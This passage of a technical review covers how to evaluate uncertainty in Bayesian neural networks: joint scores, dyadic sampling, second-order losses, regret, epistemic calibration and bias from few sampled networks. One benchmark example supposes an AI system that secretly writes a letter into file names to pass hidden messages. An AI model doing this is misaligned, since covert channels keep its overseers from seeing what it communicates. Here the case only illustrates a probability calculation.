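Methods with a lower ten-input loss on the testbed had much lower regret, which is the total expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. The single-input loss was not significantly correlated with regret. The sampler was too slow to include.

This supports the case for joint scores, but the correlation rests on only six methods. The two with good joint predictions both use prior functions, so the experiment can't separate the value of joint predictions in general from the value of this technique for exploration. The six methods' average single-input losses also lie between 0.128 and 0.130, a range so narrow that it could hardly explain large differences in regret.

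Single-input accuracy did matter in a newer experiment where the methods differed more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight approximate models on 1,000 problems based on the testbed. It studied coherence, a property that exact Bayesian updating always has. A coherent model's current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after an update, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A 50% forecast of rain is incoherent if tonight's pressure reading is equally likely to change it to 40% or 80%, because those average 60%.

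Two standard formulas for choosing which inputs to label next always agree for a coherent model. For the eight approximate models, they disagreed in 26% to 80% of cases. The average harm from a disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the model's single-input error but only 0.24 with its incoherence. Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the experiment did not measure the testbed's ten-input loss, so it doesn't contradict the bandit result. But it shows that someone choosing a model for sequential decisions should also check single-input accuracy.

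### Why random inputs stop working, and dyadic sampling

Joint scores on randomly chosen inputs become uninformative when the inputs have many dimensions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain this with a bag of coins, each with its own unknown probability of heads. If the bag holds 1,000 coins and each test consists of ten random picks, a coin repeats in only about 4% of tests. In the other 96%, a model that learns from earlier flips does no better than one that always predicts 50:50.

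Similarly, two random photographs usually have little in common, so knowing the label of one is almost no help in predicting the label of the other. Testing more inputs at a time helps little. In a simple classification problem with ten-dimensional inputs, the ideal forecaster's loss was still more than half that of a forecaster that always answered 50:50, even with 10,000 inputs at a time.

One solution is dyadic sampling, in which the evaluator draws two inputs at random and then fills a list of ten by repeatedly picking one of the two. A good joint prediction has to reflect the relation between labels for the same input without implying that the two inputs behave alike.

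Repeating only one input would not test the second requirement. Suppose each of two coins always lands the same way, and their unknown sides are independent. If one lands heads five times and the other lands tails five times, the correct forecast gives this result a probability of 1/4, a loss of 1.39. Treating all ten flips as independent gives 1/1024, a loss of 6.93. A model that treats the two coins as one predicts that all ten flips will match, so it gives this result zero probability, an infinite loss. But on ten flips of just one coin, that model would score as well as the correct one.

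With 100-dimensional inputs on the testbed, evaluating predictions for ten random inputs together distinguished the methods no better than evaluating one at a time. Dyadic sampling distinguished the methods clearly and ranked them much as the original two-dimensional test had. Prior functions also helped with larger training sets than before.

Dyadic sampling has limits, which its inventors acknowledge. A model could predict pairs of inputs well but larger groups badly, although this can't happen with Gaussian processes, where the relationships between pairs determine the whole distribution. Kirsch and colleagues object that dyadic sampling essentially tests only whether a model can update on two fixed examples, and propose tests closer to practical use, such as choosing which examples to label.

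### Real data has only one label per input

Osband and colleagues also applied dyadic sampling to ten real datasets, including wine ratings, handwritten digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. After tuning, the methods did not differ significantly on single inputs, but they differed greatly on sets of repeated inputs. Their joint losses on the real datasets correlated with those on the testbed at 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). Prior functions can't match the true process that generated the real data, so their advantage doesn't depend on having exactly the right distribution.

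However, the test measures something different on real data. The testbed can draw a new label each time an input is repeated, but a real dataset has only one label per image, so the evaluator copies it. Suppose half of all people call a drawing a rabbit and the other half call it a duck. The correct probability that five people will all say "rabbit" is 1/32. If the evaluator copies one person's answer five times, the correct forecast has a loss of 3.47, while a model that wrongly treats the answer as fixed but unknown has a loss of only 0.69.

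Copying labels therefore rewards models for treating all uncertainty as epistemic. Osband and colleagues defend the practice by pointing out that ordinary networks classify these datasets accurately, which would be impossible if the labels were very random. This defence is reasonable for clear photographs of digits, but not for medical images on which experts disagree. There, the evaluator would need several independent labels per image.

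*Epistemic Neural Networks* uses the same test on ImageNet. It introduces the epinet, a small network added to an existing one. The epinet takes random numbers as an extra input, and the variation in its output represents epistemic uncertainty. With an epinet, a standard image classifier had a much lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, even though it had fewer weights than two of the ensemble's networks. Adding the epinet hardly changed the classifier's single-input loss. An epinet isn't a BNN, because it doesn't define a distribution over the original network's weights, but joint scores apply to it too.

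The researchers acknowledge that a model could score well on the test just by detecting exact copies of an image. They repeated the test with randomly cropped and flipped copies and found similar results. This change rules out exact matching, but it doesn't solve the problem of copied labels.

### When to use a joint score

Kirsch and colleagues argue that neither score is always better. The single-input loss measures how well a model will predict if it stays fixed, and the joint loss measures how well it will predict as it learns from new data. In principle, a BNN can learn without retraining by giving more weight to the sampled networks that predicted the new labels well. This reweighting raised the probability of a second dog from 0.40 to 0.64.

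They tested this kind of updating on handwritten digits, with 10,000 sampled networks from Monte Carlo dropout and five new labels at a time:

| New examples | Accuracy change, reweighting | Accuracy change, retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Chosen to be informative | −5.7 points | +2.0 points |

Reweighting did not help with random examples and did harm with informative ones, where a good joint prediction should have helped most. This was an initial experiment with one method, and dropout's joint predictions were also poor on the testbed. Still, the result suggests that at least some BNNs can't yet provide the main practical benefit expected of joint predictions.

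Good joint predictions may also matter for a fixed model if one decision depends on several outcomes. Suppose a laboratory can test two molecules, each with a 30% chance of working. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 51%. If they are so similar that they will succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%, and the laboratory should replace one of them. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) applies epistemic neural networks to this kind of choice, and *TerraBind* (2026) uses an epinet to predict how strongly molecules bind to a target. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) describes the use of an epinet in Meta's system for recommending new content.

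Single-input scores are enough for software that labels one photograph at a time and never learns from the results. When a decision depends on a known combination of outcomes, evaluators can often score that combination directly. The power company can use CRPS to compare its forecast of total demand with the actual total, and would quickly discover that a standard deviation of 14 is far too small. This approach leaves fewer test cases, because a year of data from 100 houses contains 36,500 individual outcomes but only 365 daily totals.

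## Checking the model's uncertainty about itself

Joint scores test the disagreement between sampled networks through its effect on combinations of outcomes. Many users want to use the disagreement itself to judge how far to trust a single prediction. A doctor might act on a BNN's predicted risk of 0.7 if every sampled network gave a risk close to 0.7, but order another test if the networks ranged from 0.4 to 1. Software usually reports this disagreement as the epistemic part of the prediction's entropy or variance. This quantity is meant to describe the model's uncertainty about itself, and ordinary test data can't show whether it is correct.

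### What one label leaves open

Suppose the three sampled networks of BNN A all give an event a probability of 0.7, while those of BNN B give it 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Both average 0.7. If the event happens, both models have a log score of log 0.7 = −0.36, and if it doesn't, both score −1.20. Their Brier scores are equal too, and so is their calibration. If the two models have the same average on every input, a million test cases can't separate them. Yet A's mutual information is zero and B's is 0.18 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.)

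An evaluator could score the networks separately and average their scores. If the event happens, A still scores −0.36, but B scores −0.42. This method distinguishes the models, but it always favours the one whose networks agree, whether or not the data justify the agreement.

### Why no loss on single labels rewards honesty

A distribution over probabilities is called a second-order prediction. A BNN produces one through its sampled networks, and some other networks output one directly. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines how networks of the second type are trained. Several training methods score a second-order prediction by averaging the losses of all the probabilities in it, as when A and B were scored separately.

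If a coin lands heads in seven of ten flips, and every probability of heads was equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with 95% of its probability between 0.39 and 0.89. The log loss per flip, averaged over this posterior, is 0.655. A forecaster who claims to be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7 has a lower loss, 0.611. This loss therefore rewards false certainty, however many times the coin is flipped.

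One remedy is to add a penalty equal to λ times the prediction's divergence from a uniform distribution. The penalty prevents the prediction from collapsing to a single value, but makes the amount of uncertainty depend on λ. For the ten flips, minimizing the total log loss plus this penalty gives a second-order prediction with a standard deviation of 0.05 for λ = 0.1, 0.13 for λ = 1 and 0.25 for λ = 10. The prediction for λ = 1 is the exact posterior for a uniform prior, but the flips provide no basis for choosing that prior or that λ. Bengs and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty has no ground truth in the data, and that learning it seems to require a prior.

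That left open whether someone could invent a better loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the criticism to any loss L that compares a second-order prediction with one label. Suppose a forecaster believes Q, a distribution over the true probability p, but reports R. The expected loss is

E[L(R, y)], with p drawn from Q and y then drawn with probability p

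For a yes-or-no event, this equals

m L(R, 1) + (1 − m) L(R, 0)

where m is the mean of Q. The spread of Q has dropped out. A forecaster who shares A's belief and one who shares B's both have m = 0.7, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. If A's belief were the uniquely best report for the first forecaster, it would also be the best report for the second, who would have to lie. No such loss can be strictly proper.

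This rules out a class of evaluation metrics, but it doesn't show that a BNN's epistemic uncertainty is wrong, since the posterior comes from Bayes' rule and not from minimising a second-order loss. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes a common metric for uncertainty-aware classifiers that adds the distance between the prediction and the label to a penalty for imprecise predictions. The metric may be useful for choosing a model that balances accuracy against imprecision, but users have to set the balance with a trade-off parameter, and single labels aren't enough to determine which setting rewards honest reports of uncertainty.

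### Two labels for the same input

The argument fails if each input has more than one label. Suppose a model reports a mean of 0.5 for a large group of photographs, together with a variance σ² for the true probabilities. If the photographs are all equally ambiguous, σ² is zero, and two independent labels for the same photograph are both "cat" 25% of the time. If half of them clearly show cats and half clearly show dogs, σ² is 0.25, and both labels are "cat" 50% of the time. In general,

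P(both labels positive) = m² + σ²

so pairs of labels can check the reported variance. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) builds on this idea. A model is second-order calibrated if, among the inputs that receive the same mean and variance, the true probabilities really have that mean and variance. Unlike a test that only ranks inputs, this one checks whether the uncertainty has the right size.

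This variance is the variation between inputs that the model treats alike, and it is epistemic because a better model could tell those inputs apart. The practical difficulty is getting more than one label for the same input. Two people can easily label the same photograph, but we can observe only once whether a patient develops a disease in a given year.

### Regret

Another way to give epistemic uncertainty something to be right about is to treat it as a forecast of error. Regret is the difference between a model's expected loss and that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true probabilities. For log loss it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction q from the true probability p:

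regret = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the true probability is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.9, its expected log loss is 0.765 nats. Predicting 0.7 would give 0.611, so the regret is 0.154. The 0.611 is aleatoric, because no predictor can avoid it.

Regret depends on the loss. For the same prediction, the Brier regret is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the loss only counts wrong labels, the regret is zero, because 0.9 and 0.7 lead to the same label.

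Mutual information is the regret that a BNN expects of itself. Suppose the prediction of 0.9 is the average of three sampled networks that give 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. According to the posterior, each network is equally likely to be right:

| If the true probability is | Regret of predicting 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.017 |
| Average | 0.010 |

The average, 0.010 nats, equals the mutual information. Similarly, the expected regret for squared error is the variance between the networks' means. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) derives a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty for each loss from this principle. When the loss counts wrong labels, the measure is zero in this example because all three networks choose the same label.

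Since the true probability is 0.7, the actual regret is 0.154, about 16 times the model's estimate. An evaluation of epistemic uncertainty should detect this error, but calculating the actual regret requires the true probability. Ordinary labels let us calculate only the total loss, and for real data nobody knows how much of that is unavoidable.

### What the stand-in tasks reward

Because researchers usually can't measure regret, they evaluate epistemic uncertainty on tasks they can score with ordinary data. In out-of-distribution detection, the evaluator checks whether uncertainty is higher on inputs from a different source than the training data. In active learning, the model selects which inputs people should label next, and the evaluator measures how well it predicts after retraining. In selective prediction, the model makes no prediction on the inputs where it is most uncertain, and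 the evaluator measures the loss on the rest.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, worked out which score would be ideal for each task if everything were known, and added a task that measures regret directly:

| Task | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | How much more common the input is in the other source than in the training source |
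| Active learning | How much a label for it would reduce the retrained model's loss over all inputs |
| Selective prediction | Expected loss: the unavoidable part plus the regret |
| Regret task | Regret alone |

The ideal score for out-of-distribution detection doesn't depend on labels. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a perfect detector flags all of its images, even if the model labels them all correctly. There was a similar mismatch in the earlier HMC study, where HMC was slightly better than an ensemble at flagging unfamiliar images but much worse at labelling corrupted ones. In active learning, the value of a label depends on how it affects predictions for other inputs, so an input with a large regret isn't worth labelling if nothing else resembles it. Mutual information is the ideal score when the goal of active learning is to learn as much as possible about the weights from one label,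 but benchmarks normally measure accuracy instead.

Selective prediction and the regret task can also conflict. For one photograph, the true probabilities are 50% cat and 50% dog, and the model predicts the same. Its expected log loss is 0.69, and its regret is zero. Another photograph certainly shows a cat, but the model gives cat a probability of only 55%, so its loss and regret are both 0.60. If the model may decline one photograph, it must decline the ambiguous one to do well at selective prediction but the clear one to do well at the regret task.

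Someone may want to limit both the loss and the regret on the accepted inputs. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score is then a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × (unavoidable loss) + λ × (regret)

with λ between ½ and 1. Selective prediction is the case λ = ½, and the regret task is λ = 1. For the two photographs, the order reverses once λ exceeds about 0.54, so even a small extra weight on regret can change which input the model should decline.

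To see how much the ideal scores differ, they fitted a Bayesian regression to 50 points from a known curve. The curve oscillates rapidly in one region, another region has very little training data, and the data in a third are very noisy. They used each ideal score to select 20% of the inputs. Of the inputs selected for either selective prediction or regret, only 26% were selected for both. The same measure of overlap was at most 1% between selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection, and between selective prediction and either version of active learning. The model was correctly specified and every score was exact, so better estimates would not have increased the overlap.

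### How the ranking of fourteen methods depends on the task

The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. Paplhám and colleagues used the share of votes for each label as a stand-in for its true probability. They trained the networks on the usual single label per photograph and used each method's epistemic estimate as its score.

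For the regret task, they accepted a given share of the photographs, starting with those of lowest epistemic uncertainty, and calculated the average regret among them. They averaged the results over all shares and rescaled them so that 0 is the ideal order and 1 is a random one. The table shows each method's rank:

| Method | Unfamiliar images | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret (log loss) | Regret (Brier) |
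|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Variational inference | 9 | 14 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Laplace (last layer) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| SubEnsemble | 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (10%) | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
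| DropConnect | 10 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (50%) | 7 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| PostNet | 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| NatPN | 14 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Evidential networks, PostNet and NatPN output a distribution over class probabilities directly. SNGP and DDU use a single network and account for how much an input differs from the training data. BatchEnsemble and SubEnsemble share weights between members, and DropConnect switches off random connections instead of whole units. The column for unfamiliar images uses CIFAR-100.

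The deep ensemble ranks first at recognising unfamiliar images and at active learning, but eighth at identifying where its regret is high, with a score of 0.478 (lower is better). SWAG ranks near the bottom on unfamiliar images but second on regret, with 0.246. Variational inference ranks last at active learning and fourth on regret. The typical regret score, about 0.48, is roughly halfway between a random order and the ideal one. NatPN's score of 1.86 is worse than random, so its epistemic estimate tends to be lowest where its errors are largest.

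A model can rank well on regret and still predict poorly. Without the rescaling, the evidential network's average regret was 0.81 nats, the largest of all, compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble and 0.11 for SWAG. It made large errors but was good at locating them. Its rank also depends on the loss, and under the Brier score it is thirteenth. The regret rankings under log loss, Brier score and wrong labels have pairwise correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44.

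Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison on DCIC, a collection of eight real datasets with several labels per image, covering subjects such as plankton and tree species. They also used APPA-REAL, in which people guessed the ages of faces. The table gives rank correlations between the rankings of the methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two of the numbers are for unfamiliar inputs, one for inputs similar to the training data and the other for inputs very different from it. "Repeat run" compares two runs of the regret task with different random seeds.

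| Data | Regret and unfamiliar inputs | Regret and active learning | Regret and selective prediction | Repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| DCIC (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 / 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians leave out three datasets where the regret ranking was too unstable to interpret. With fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.65 across methods of this kind. A moderate relation between detecting unfamiliar images and finding regret therefore remains possible, and APPA-REAL may be an example. But the two tasks can't replace each other, because the regret ranking on CIFAR-10H barely changed between runs.

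The evidence against active learning as a stand-in is stronger, because Paplhám and colleagues also tried choosing inputs by their true regret, as a perfect epistemic estimate would. On DCIC with one label per image, choosing by true regret did worse than random choice in every run on six of the seven datasets tested. Across all seven, standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, beat true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. True regret did beat random choice on APPA-REAL, but because a perfect estimate can do worse than random choice, active learning results don't show how good an epistemic estimate is.

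Active learning results depend mostly on how well a model predicts. In a comparison of 31 ways of choosing which examples to label for the same network, accuracy correlated with low average regret at 0.76 under log loss and 0.98 under the Brier score. It correlated much less with how well the network identified where its regret was high, at 0.17 and 0.47 respectively. Hofman and colleagues, whose *probly* library supplied the methods for this comparison, reached a similar view. On CIFAR-10, they attribute the advantage of ensembles mainly to better predictions, because ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples already matched a single network that chose its own. On two numerical tabular datasets, most methods failed to beat a single network trained on randomly chosen examples, and choosing by total uncertainty worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty.

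Selective prediction agrees with the regret task, but Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the data. On CIFAR-10H, regret makes up 69% of the expected loss, and ranking the photographs by regret or by expected loss gives almost the same order. When they trained the DCIC networks on the full distribution of votes, the typical share of regret fell from 59% to 37%, because the predictions moved closer to the votes, leaving mostly unavoidable loss. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.25. Selective prediction may therefore become a worse test of epistemic uncertainty as models improve.

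### Do two estimates measure two things?

Mucsányi and colleagues (2024) compared nineteen methods and found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between their aleatoric and epistemic estimates. They concluded that the two estimates measure the same kind of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too, for instance if a model makes most of its errors on ambiguous photographs. On CIFAR-10H, the unavoidable loss and the regret have a typical correlation of 0.87, so good estimates of them should also be strongly correlated.

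The reply is right that a high correlation proves nothing by itself, but the same experiments give other reasons to doubt the split. On CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate ordered the regret better than the epistemic one for 13 of the 14 methods. For the deep ensemble, the scores were 0.450 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.478 for the epistemic one. This may be partly because the true quantities are so closely related on that dataset. On two DCIC datasets they are nearly unrelated, with correlations of −0.16 and 0.15, so separate estimates should be most useful there. For each method, Paplhám and colleagues searched for the weighted sum of the two estimates that came closest to the ideal trade-offs between loss and regret. The best sum was typically only 4% closer than the best single estimate on one dataset and 9% closer on the other, even though they chose the weights on the test data, which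 favours the sum. Mucsányi and colleagues drew their conclusion from weak evidence, but it seems to hold for current methods.

### Votes as a substitute for the truth

All of these regret figures treat the votes of human annotators as the true probabilities. One problem is that a limited number of votes only estimates those probabilities. If the true share is 0.7, the share among fifty votes has a standard error of about 0.06. This error inflates the measured regret, because even a perfect prediction rarely matches the vote share exactly. A model that correctly predicts 0.7 would appear to have a regret of about 0.01 nats on average with fifty votes and 0.12 with five, which is nearly as large as the 0.154 for predicting 0.9.

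More votes would fix this, but not the more basic problem of what the votes mean. Suppose half of a large group of doctors read a scan as showing a tumour, half don't, and a biopsy then finds one. A model that gave the tumour a probability of 0.99 would have a regret of 1.61 nats against the votes, although it was right and the doctors were unsure. The votes are the correct reference only if the model's task is to predict what a randomly chosen annotator will say. Hofman and colleagues explicitly adopt this view, treating annotation as part of the process that generates the data and setting aside the annotators' own uncertainty.

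Using votes as the reference seems acceptable for small, blurry photographs of animals and vehicles, where votes probably reflect how much the image shows. It seems much less acceptable for medical images, where disagreement may come from differences in the annotators' training. As Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge, regret against votes also includes any shortfall from the best predictor, whether it comes from incomplete training, a network that can't represent the right answer, or something else. A BNN's mutual information covers only the uncertainty about which of its own networks is right, so it can be smaller than the measured regret even if the posterior is exact.

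### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau tries to test epistemic uncertainty without repeated labels. The method groups test inputs by the whole set of probabilities from the sampled networks, whereas ordinary calibration groups them by the average. A model is epistemically calibrated if the event's frequency in every group equals the average of that group's probabilities.

Checking calibration separately for cases where a BNN's sampled networks agree and cases where they disagree can reveal problems that ordinary calibration misses. Suppose the networks' average predicted probability of illness is 0.7 for each of 200 patients. For half of the patients the networks agree, and 80% are ill. For the other half the networks disagree, and 60% are ill. Overall, 70% are ill, so the model looks calibrated until the evaluator separates the groups.

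Hoarau also expresses the condition in terms of variance. For a group with an observed frequency r, the average squared distance between r and the networks' predictions has to equal the variance of those predictions. This sounds like a test of whether the disagreement has the right size, but the algebra shows otherwise:

average of (r − prediction)² = variance + (r − average prediction)²

The variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, which leaves the ordinary squared calibration error of the group. If r is 0.7, a set of networks that predict 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 passes, and so does a set that predict 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. If r is 0.8, both sets have a squared error of 0.01. The disagreement among a BNN's networks could be a hundred times smaller on every input, and the BNN would still pass as long as its average predictions remained right for each group.

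The practical version, the expected epistemic calibration error (EECE), divides the possible sets of predictions into bins, as ECE does for single probabilities. The number of bins grows quickly with the number of networks. Five networks with ten intervals each give 100,000 possible bins, so Hoarau suggests clustering similar sets of predictions instead.

In an artificial problem with two overlapping classes, Bayesian logistic regression, whose assumptions fit the data, was almost perfectly calibrated by this measure. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) was the worst of the methods designed to produce such a spread. Its EECE was 0.07 with 10 training examples and 0.007 with more than 50, and adding noise to the training data raised it almost tenfold. Hoarau then turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no problems. The random forest was again the worst of these methods, and Bayesian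 logistic regression, whose straight boundaries no longer suited the data, was second worst. DropConnect and Monte Carlo dropout did well. But dropout's joint predictions on the Neural Testbed were hardly better than a single network's, so a method can have a good EECE even when its disagreement carries little useful information. EECE is best understood as a finer check of the average prediction.

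### Benchmarks with known probabilities

Simulated data avoids the weaknesses of votes, because the designers can calculate the true probabilities. The Neural Testbed uses simulated points in a plane, and *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses short texts about peer review, credit risk and a spying AI. For each text, a computer draws a set of facts that determine the outcome, then writes a memo that reveals only some of them. The designers can then calculate the exact probability of the outcome by averaging over every set of facts compatible with the memo, weighting each set by its probability.

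In the spying example, an AI system writes a secret letter into a fixed position of a file name half of the time, and otherwise fills the position with a random letter. Suppose we learn from the memo that the secret is one of four letters and that one of these four appears in that position. This always happens if the system is spying, and happens with probability 4/26 if the letter is random. The probability of spying is therefore 1 / (1 + 4/26), or about 0.87.

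The benchmark can then measure log-loss regret directly. Dai and colleagues tested sixteen models, including language models, and found that more information did not always reduce regret. On the peer-review memos, the average regret of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, rose from 0.199 nats with no labelled examples to 0.411 with fifty. The average regret of Jev, a model built for such decisions, fell from 0.248 to 0.203. The models reported only one probability per memo, so the experiment had no estimates of epistemic uncertainty to compare with their regret.

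Dai and colleagues also used the known probabilities to examine tests based on repeated labels. Two labels per input are enough to estimate only the mean and variance of the true probabilities, and Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) had proposed using more labels to recover the whole distribution. With few labels per input, a prediction could closely match the distribution of label counts and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. This difference shrank as the number of labels grew.

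When the true probabilities are known, a developer can also check the size of a BNN's epistemic estimates. Rankings can't show whether the size is right, because doubling every estimate would leave all fourteen methods in the same order on every task. To check it, the developer draws many true networks from the prior, generates a training set from each and fits a BNN to each set. With the exact posterior, the average mutual information must equal the average regret, for the same reason that the posterior's intervals have the right coverage. If an approximation has an average mutual information of 0.01 and an average regret of 0.15, its networks agree with each other far too closely.

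Such a test examines the approximation only when the prior and the network are correct by construction. Jiménez and colleagues instead retrained models on many datasets from a known process that did not have to match the model. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the epistemic estimates captured only part of the variation between the retrained models and none of their shared bias. A BNN could therefore pass the developer's test and still greatly underestimate its regret on real photographs if all of its networks are wrong in the same way.

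## Errors from too few sampled networks and too little data

In practice, a model's average prediction and its score are both estimates, although most of the worked examples so far treated them as known numbers. The model is trained on one dataset, its prediction is averaged over a limited number of sampled networks, and the result is scored on a limited test set. Different training data, sampled networks or test cases would give a different score, and would sometimes change which model scores best.

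### Why few networks lower the log score

Software can estimate p, the exact posterior predictive probability of the observed label, by averaging the probabilities that S sampled networks assign to that label. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages p over repeated draws of S networks, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm falls faster below p than it rises above it. If p is 0.5, an estimate of 0.3 lowers the log score by 0.51, but an estimate of 0.7 raises it by only 0.34. *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015) attributes the same downward bias to Jensen's inequality, the general rule behind this example.

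*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2022) derives the size of the bias for a similar average. Let Y be the error of the average. Then

log(p + Y) = log p + log(1 + Y/p) ≈ log p + Y/p − Y²/(2p²)

The error Y averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. If the networks are independent draws, Y² averages Var(p)/S, where Var(p) is the variance of the probability between networks. The expected log score is therefore too low by about

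Var(p) / (2Sp²)

Suppose half of all networks give the observed label a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The exact average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, so the formula gives a bias of 0.32/S.

| Networks averaged | Expected log score | Approximation from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.204 | −1.013 |
| 2 | −0.949 | −0.853 |
| 5 | −0.774 | −0.757 |
| 10 | −0.729 | −0.725 |
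| 20 | −0.710 | −0.709 |
| No limit | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The formula works well here with about ten or more networks, but it can fail badly when only a few networks give the outcome a high probability. Suppose one network in twenty gives the observed label a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.001. The exact log score is −3.08. With ten sampled networks, the expected score is −5.03, while the formula gives −3.99. There is a 60% chance that all ten networks give the label a probability of only 0.001. Averaging is supposed to protect a BNN from confident errors in such cases, but averaging only ten networks often fails to do so.

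For a single estimate, the bias is much smaller than the random error, which is why the gravitational-wave paper treats it as negligible. In the 0.9-or-0.1 example, the variance formula in *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) gives a standard deviation of about 0.25 for the logarithm of a ten-network average, seven times the bias. But a test score averages over thousands of cases, so the random errors partly cancel, while the bias remains because it has the same sign in every case.

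The Brier score has a similar bias. For a yes-or-no event, the bias is exactly Var(p)/S if the score counts the squared error for only one of the two labels, and twice that if it counts both. In the example, the expected score counting one label is 0.41 with one network and 0.33 with two, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of networks grows.

A log score computed from ten networks is a fair score for the ten-network predictor, which is what a hospital that will run ten networks needs. It is too low as a score for the posterior the networks were sampled from, though papers often present it as one. If the networks come from a single sampling chain, the score is usually even lower than the formula suggests, because successive samples resemble each other and fifty of them may give only as much information as ten independent ones.

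### How many networks researchers use

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) describes 10 or 20 samples as standard practice for BNNs. The random error of the average prediction shrinks only as 1/√S, where S is the number of sampled networks, so halving the error takes four times as many networks. Practitioners use few samples because each additional one slows prediction. In the paper's tests, SWAG with the 30 samples its inventors recommend took more than ten times as long to make a prediction as a single network.

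*URSABench* (Vadera, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured the benefit of sampling more networks. It used two stochastic-gradient samplers with cyclical step sizes, one with momentum and one without, and averaged the results over two datasets of small photographs and two network architectures.

| Sampler | Networks | Accuracy | NLL (lower is better) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 9 | 87.6% | 0.484 | 14 hours |
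| Without momentum | 50 | 88.1% | 0.453 | 64 hours |
| With momentum | 9 | 87.3% | 0.506 | 14 hours |
| With momentum | 50 | 88.0% | 0.446 | 64 hours |

The sampler without momentum has the better NLL with nine networks, but the momentum sampler has the better NLL with 50. A third method, which samples only within a small subspace of the weights, had an NLL of 0.482, which is better than the momentum sampler's result with nine networks but worse than its result with 50. These averages have no margins of error, and the smaller differences may be due to chance. The longer runs also had more time to explore the posterior, so averaging over more networks is not the only cause of the improvement. On ImageNet, doubling the number of networks from three to six improved the NLL by less than 0.01 for both samplers.

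Hardware can also limit the number of networks. Vadera and colleagues could fit only 12 of their 50 large networks into the memory of a small computer of the kind used in robots and cameras. On CIFAR-10, those 12 together had an NLL of 0.140 and took about twelve times as long per prediction as one ordinary network, which had an NLL of 0.138. A score measured on a server with all 50 would not have described the 12-network predictor on the device.

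### Extrapolating to infinitely many networks

Because the bias shrinks predictably, an evaluator can estimate the score that an unlimited number of networks would reach. Nowozin (2018), in *Debiasing Evidence Approximations*, showed for a related estimator that the bias is of order 1/S, so doubling S should roughly halve it. In the example above, the score rises by 0.019 between 10 and 20 networks, so the remaining bias should also be about 0.019. Adding this to the 20-network score gives −0.691, close to the true limit of −0.693.

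In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) tested whether their cold posterior effect came from sampling too few networks. Their standard runs produced only 27 networks for photographs and seven for film reviews. The ordinary posterior, at a temperature of 1, covers more varied networks than a cold one, so a limited sample from it should have a larger bias. With enough samples, it might have outperformed the cold posterior.

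They modelled the expected NLL as

C(S) = C(∞) + a₁/S + a₂/S²

and estimated the three constants by regression on the scores they had observed at different values of S. For CIFAR-10, they used only values of S from 20 upwards, where the approximation should be good. At a temperature of 1, the estimated limit was 0.341. More sampling would have improved the predictions, but not by enough to match the cold posteriors, so Wenzel and colleagues rejected the explanation.

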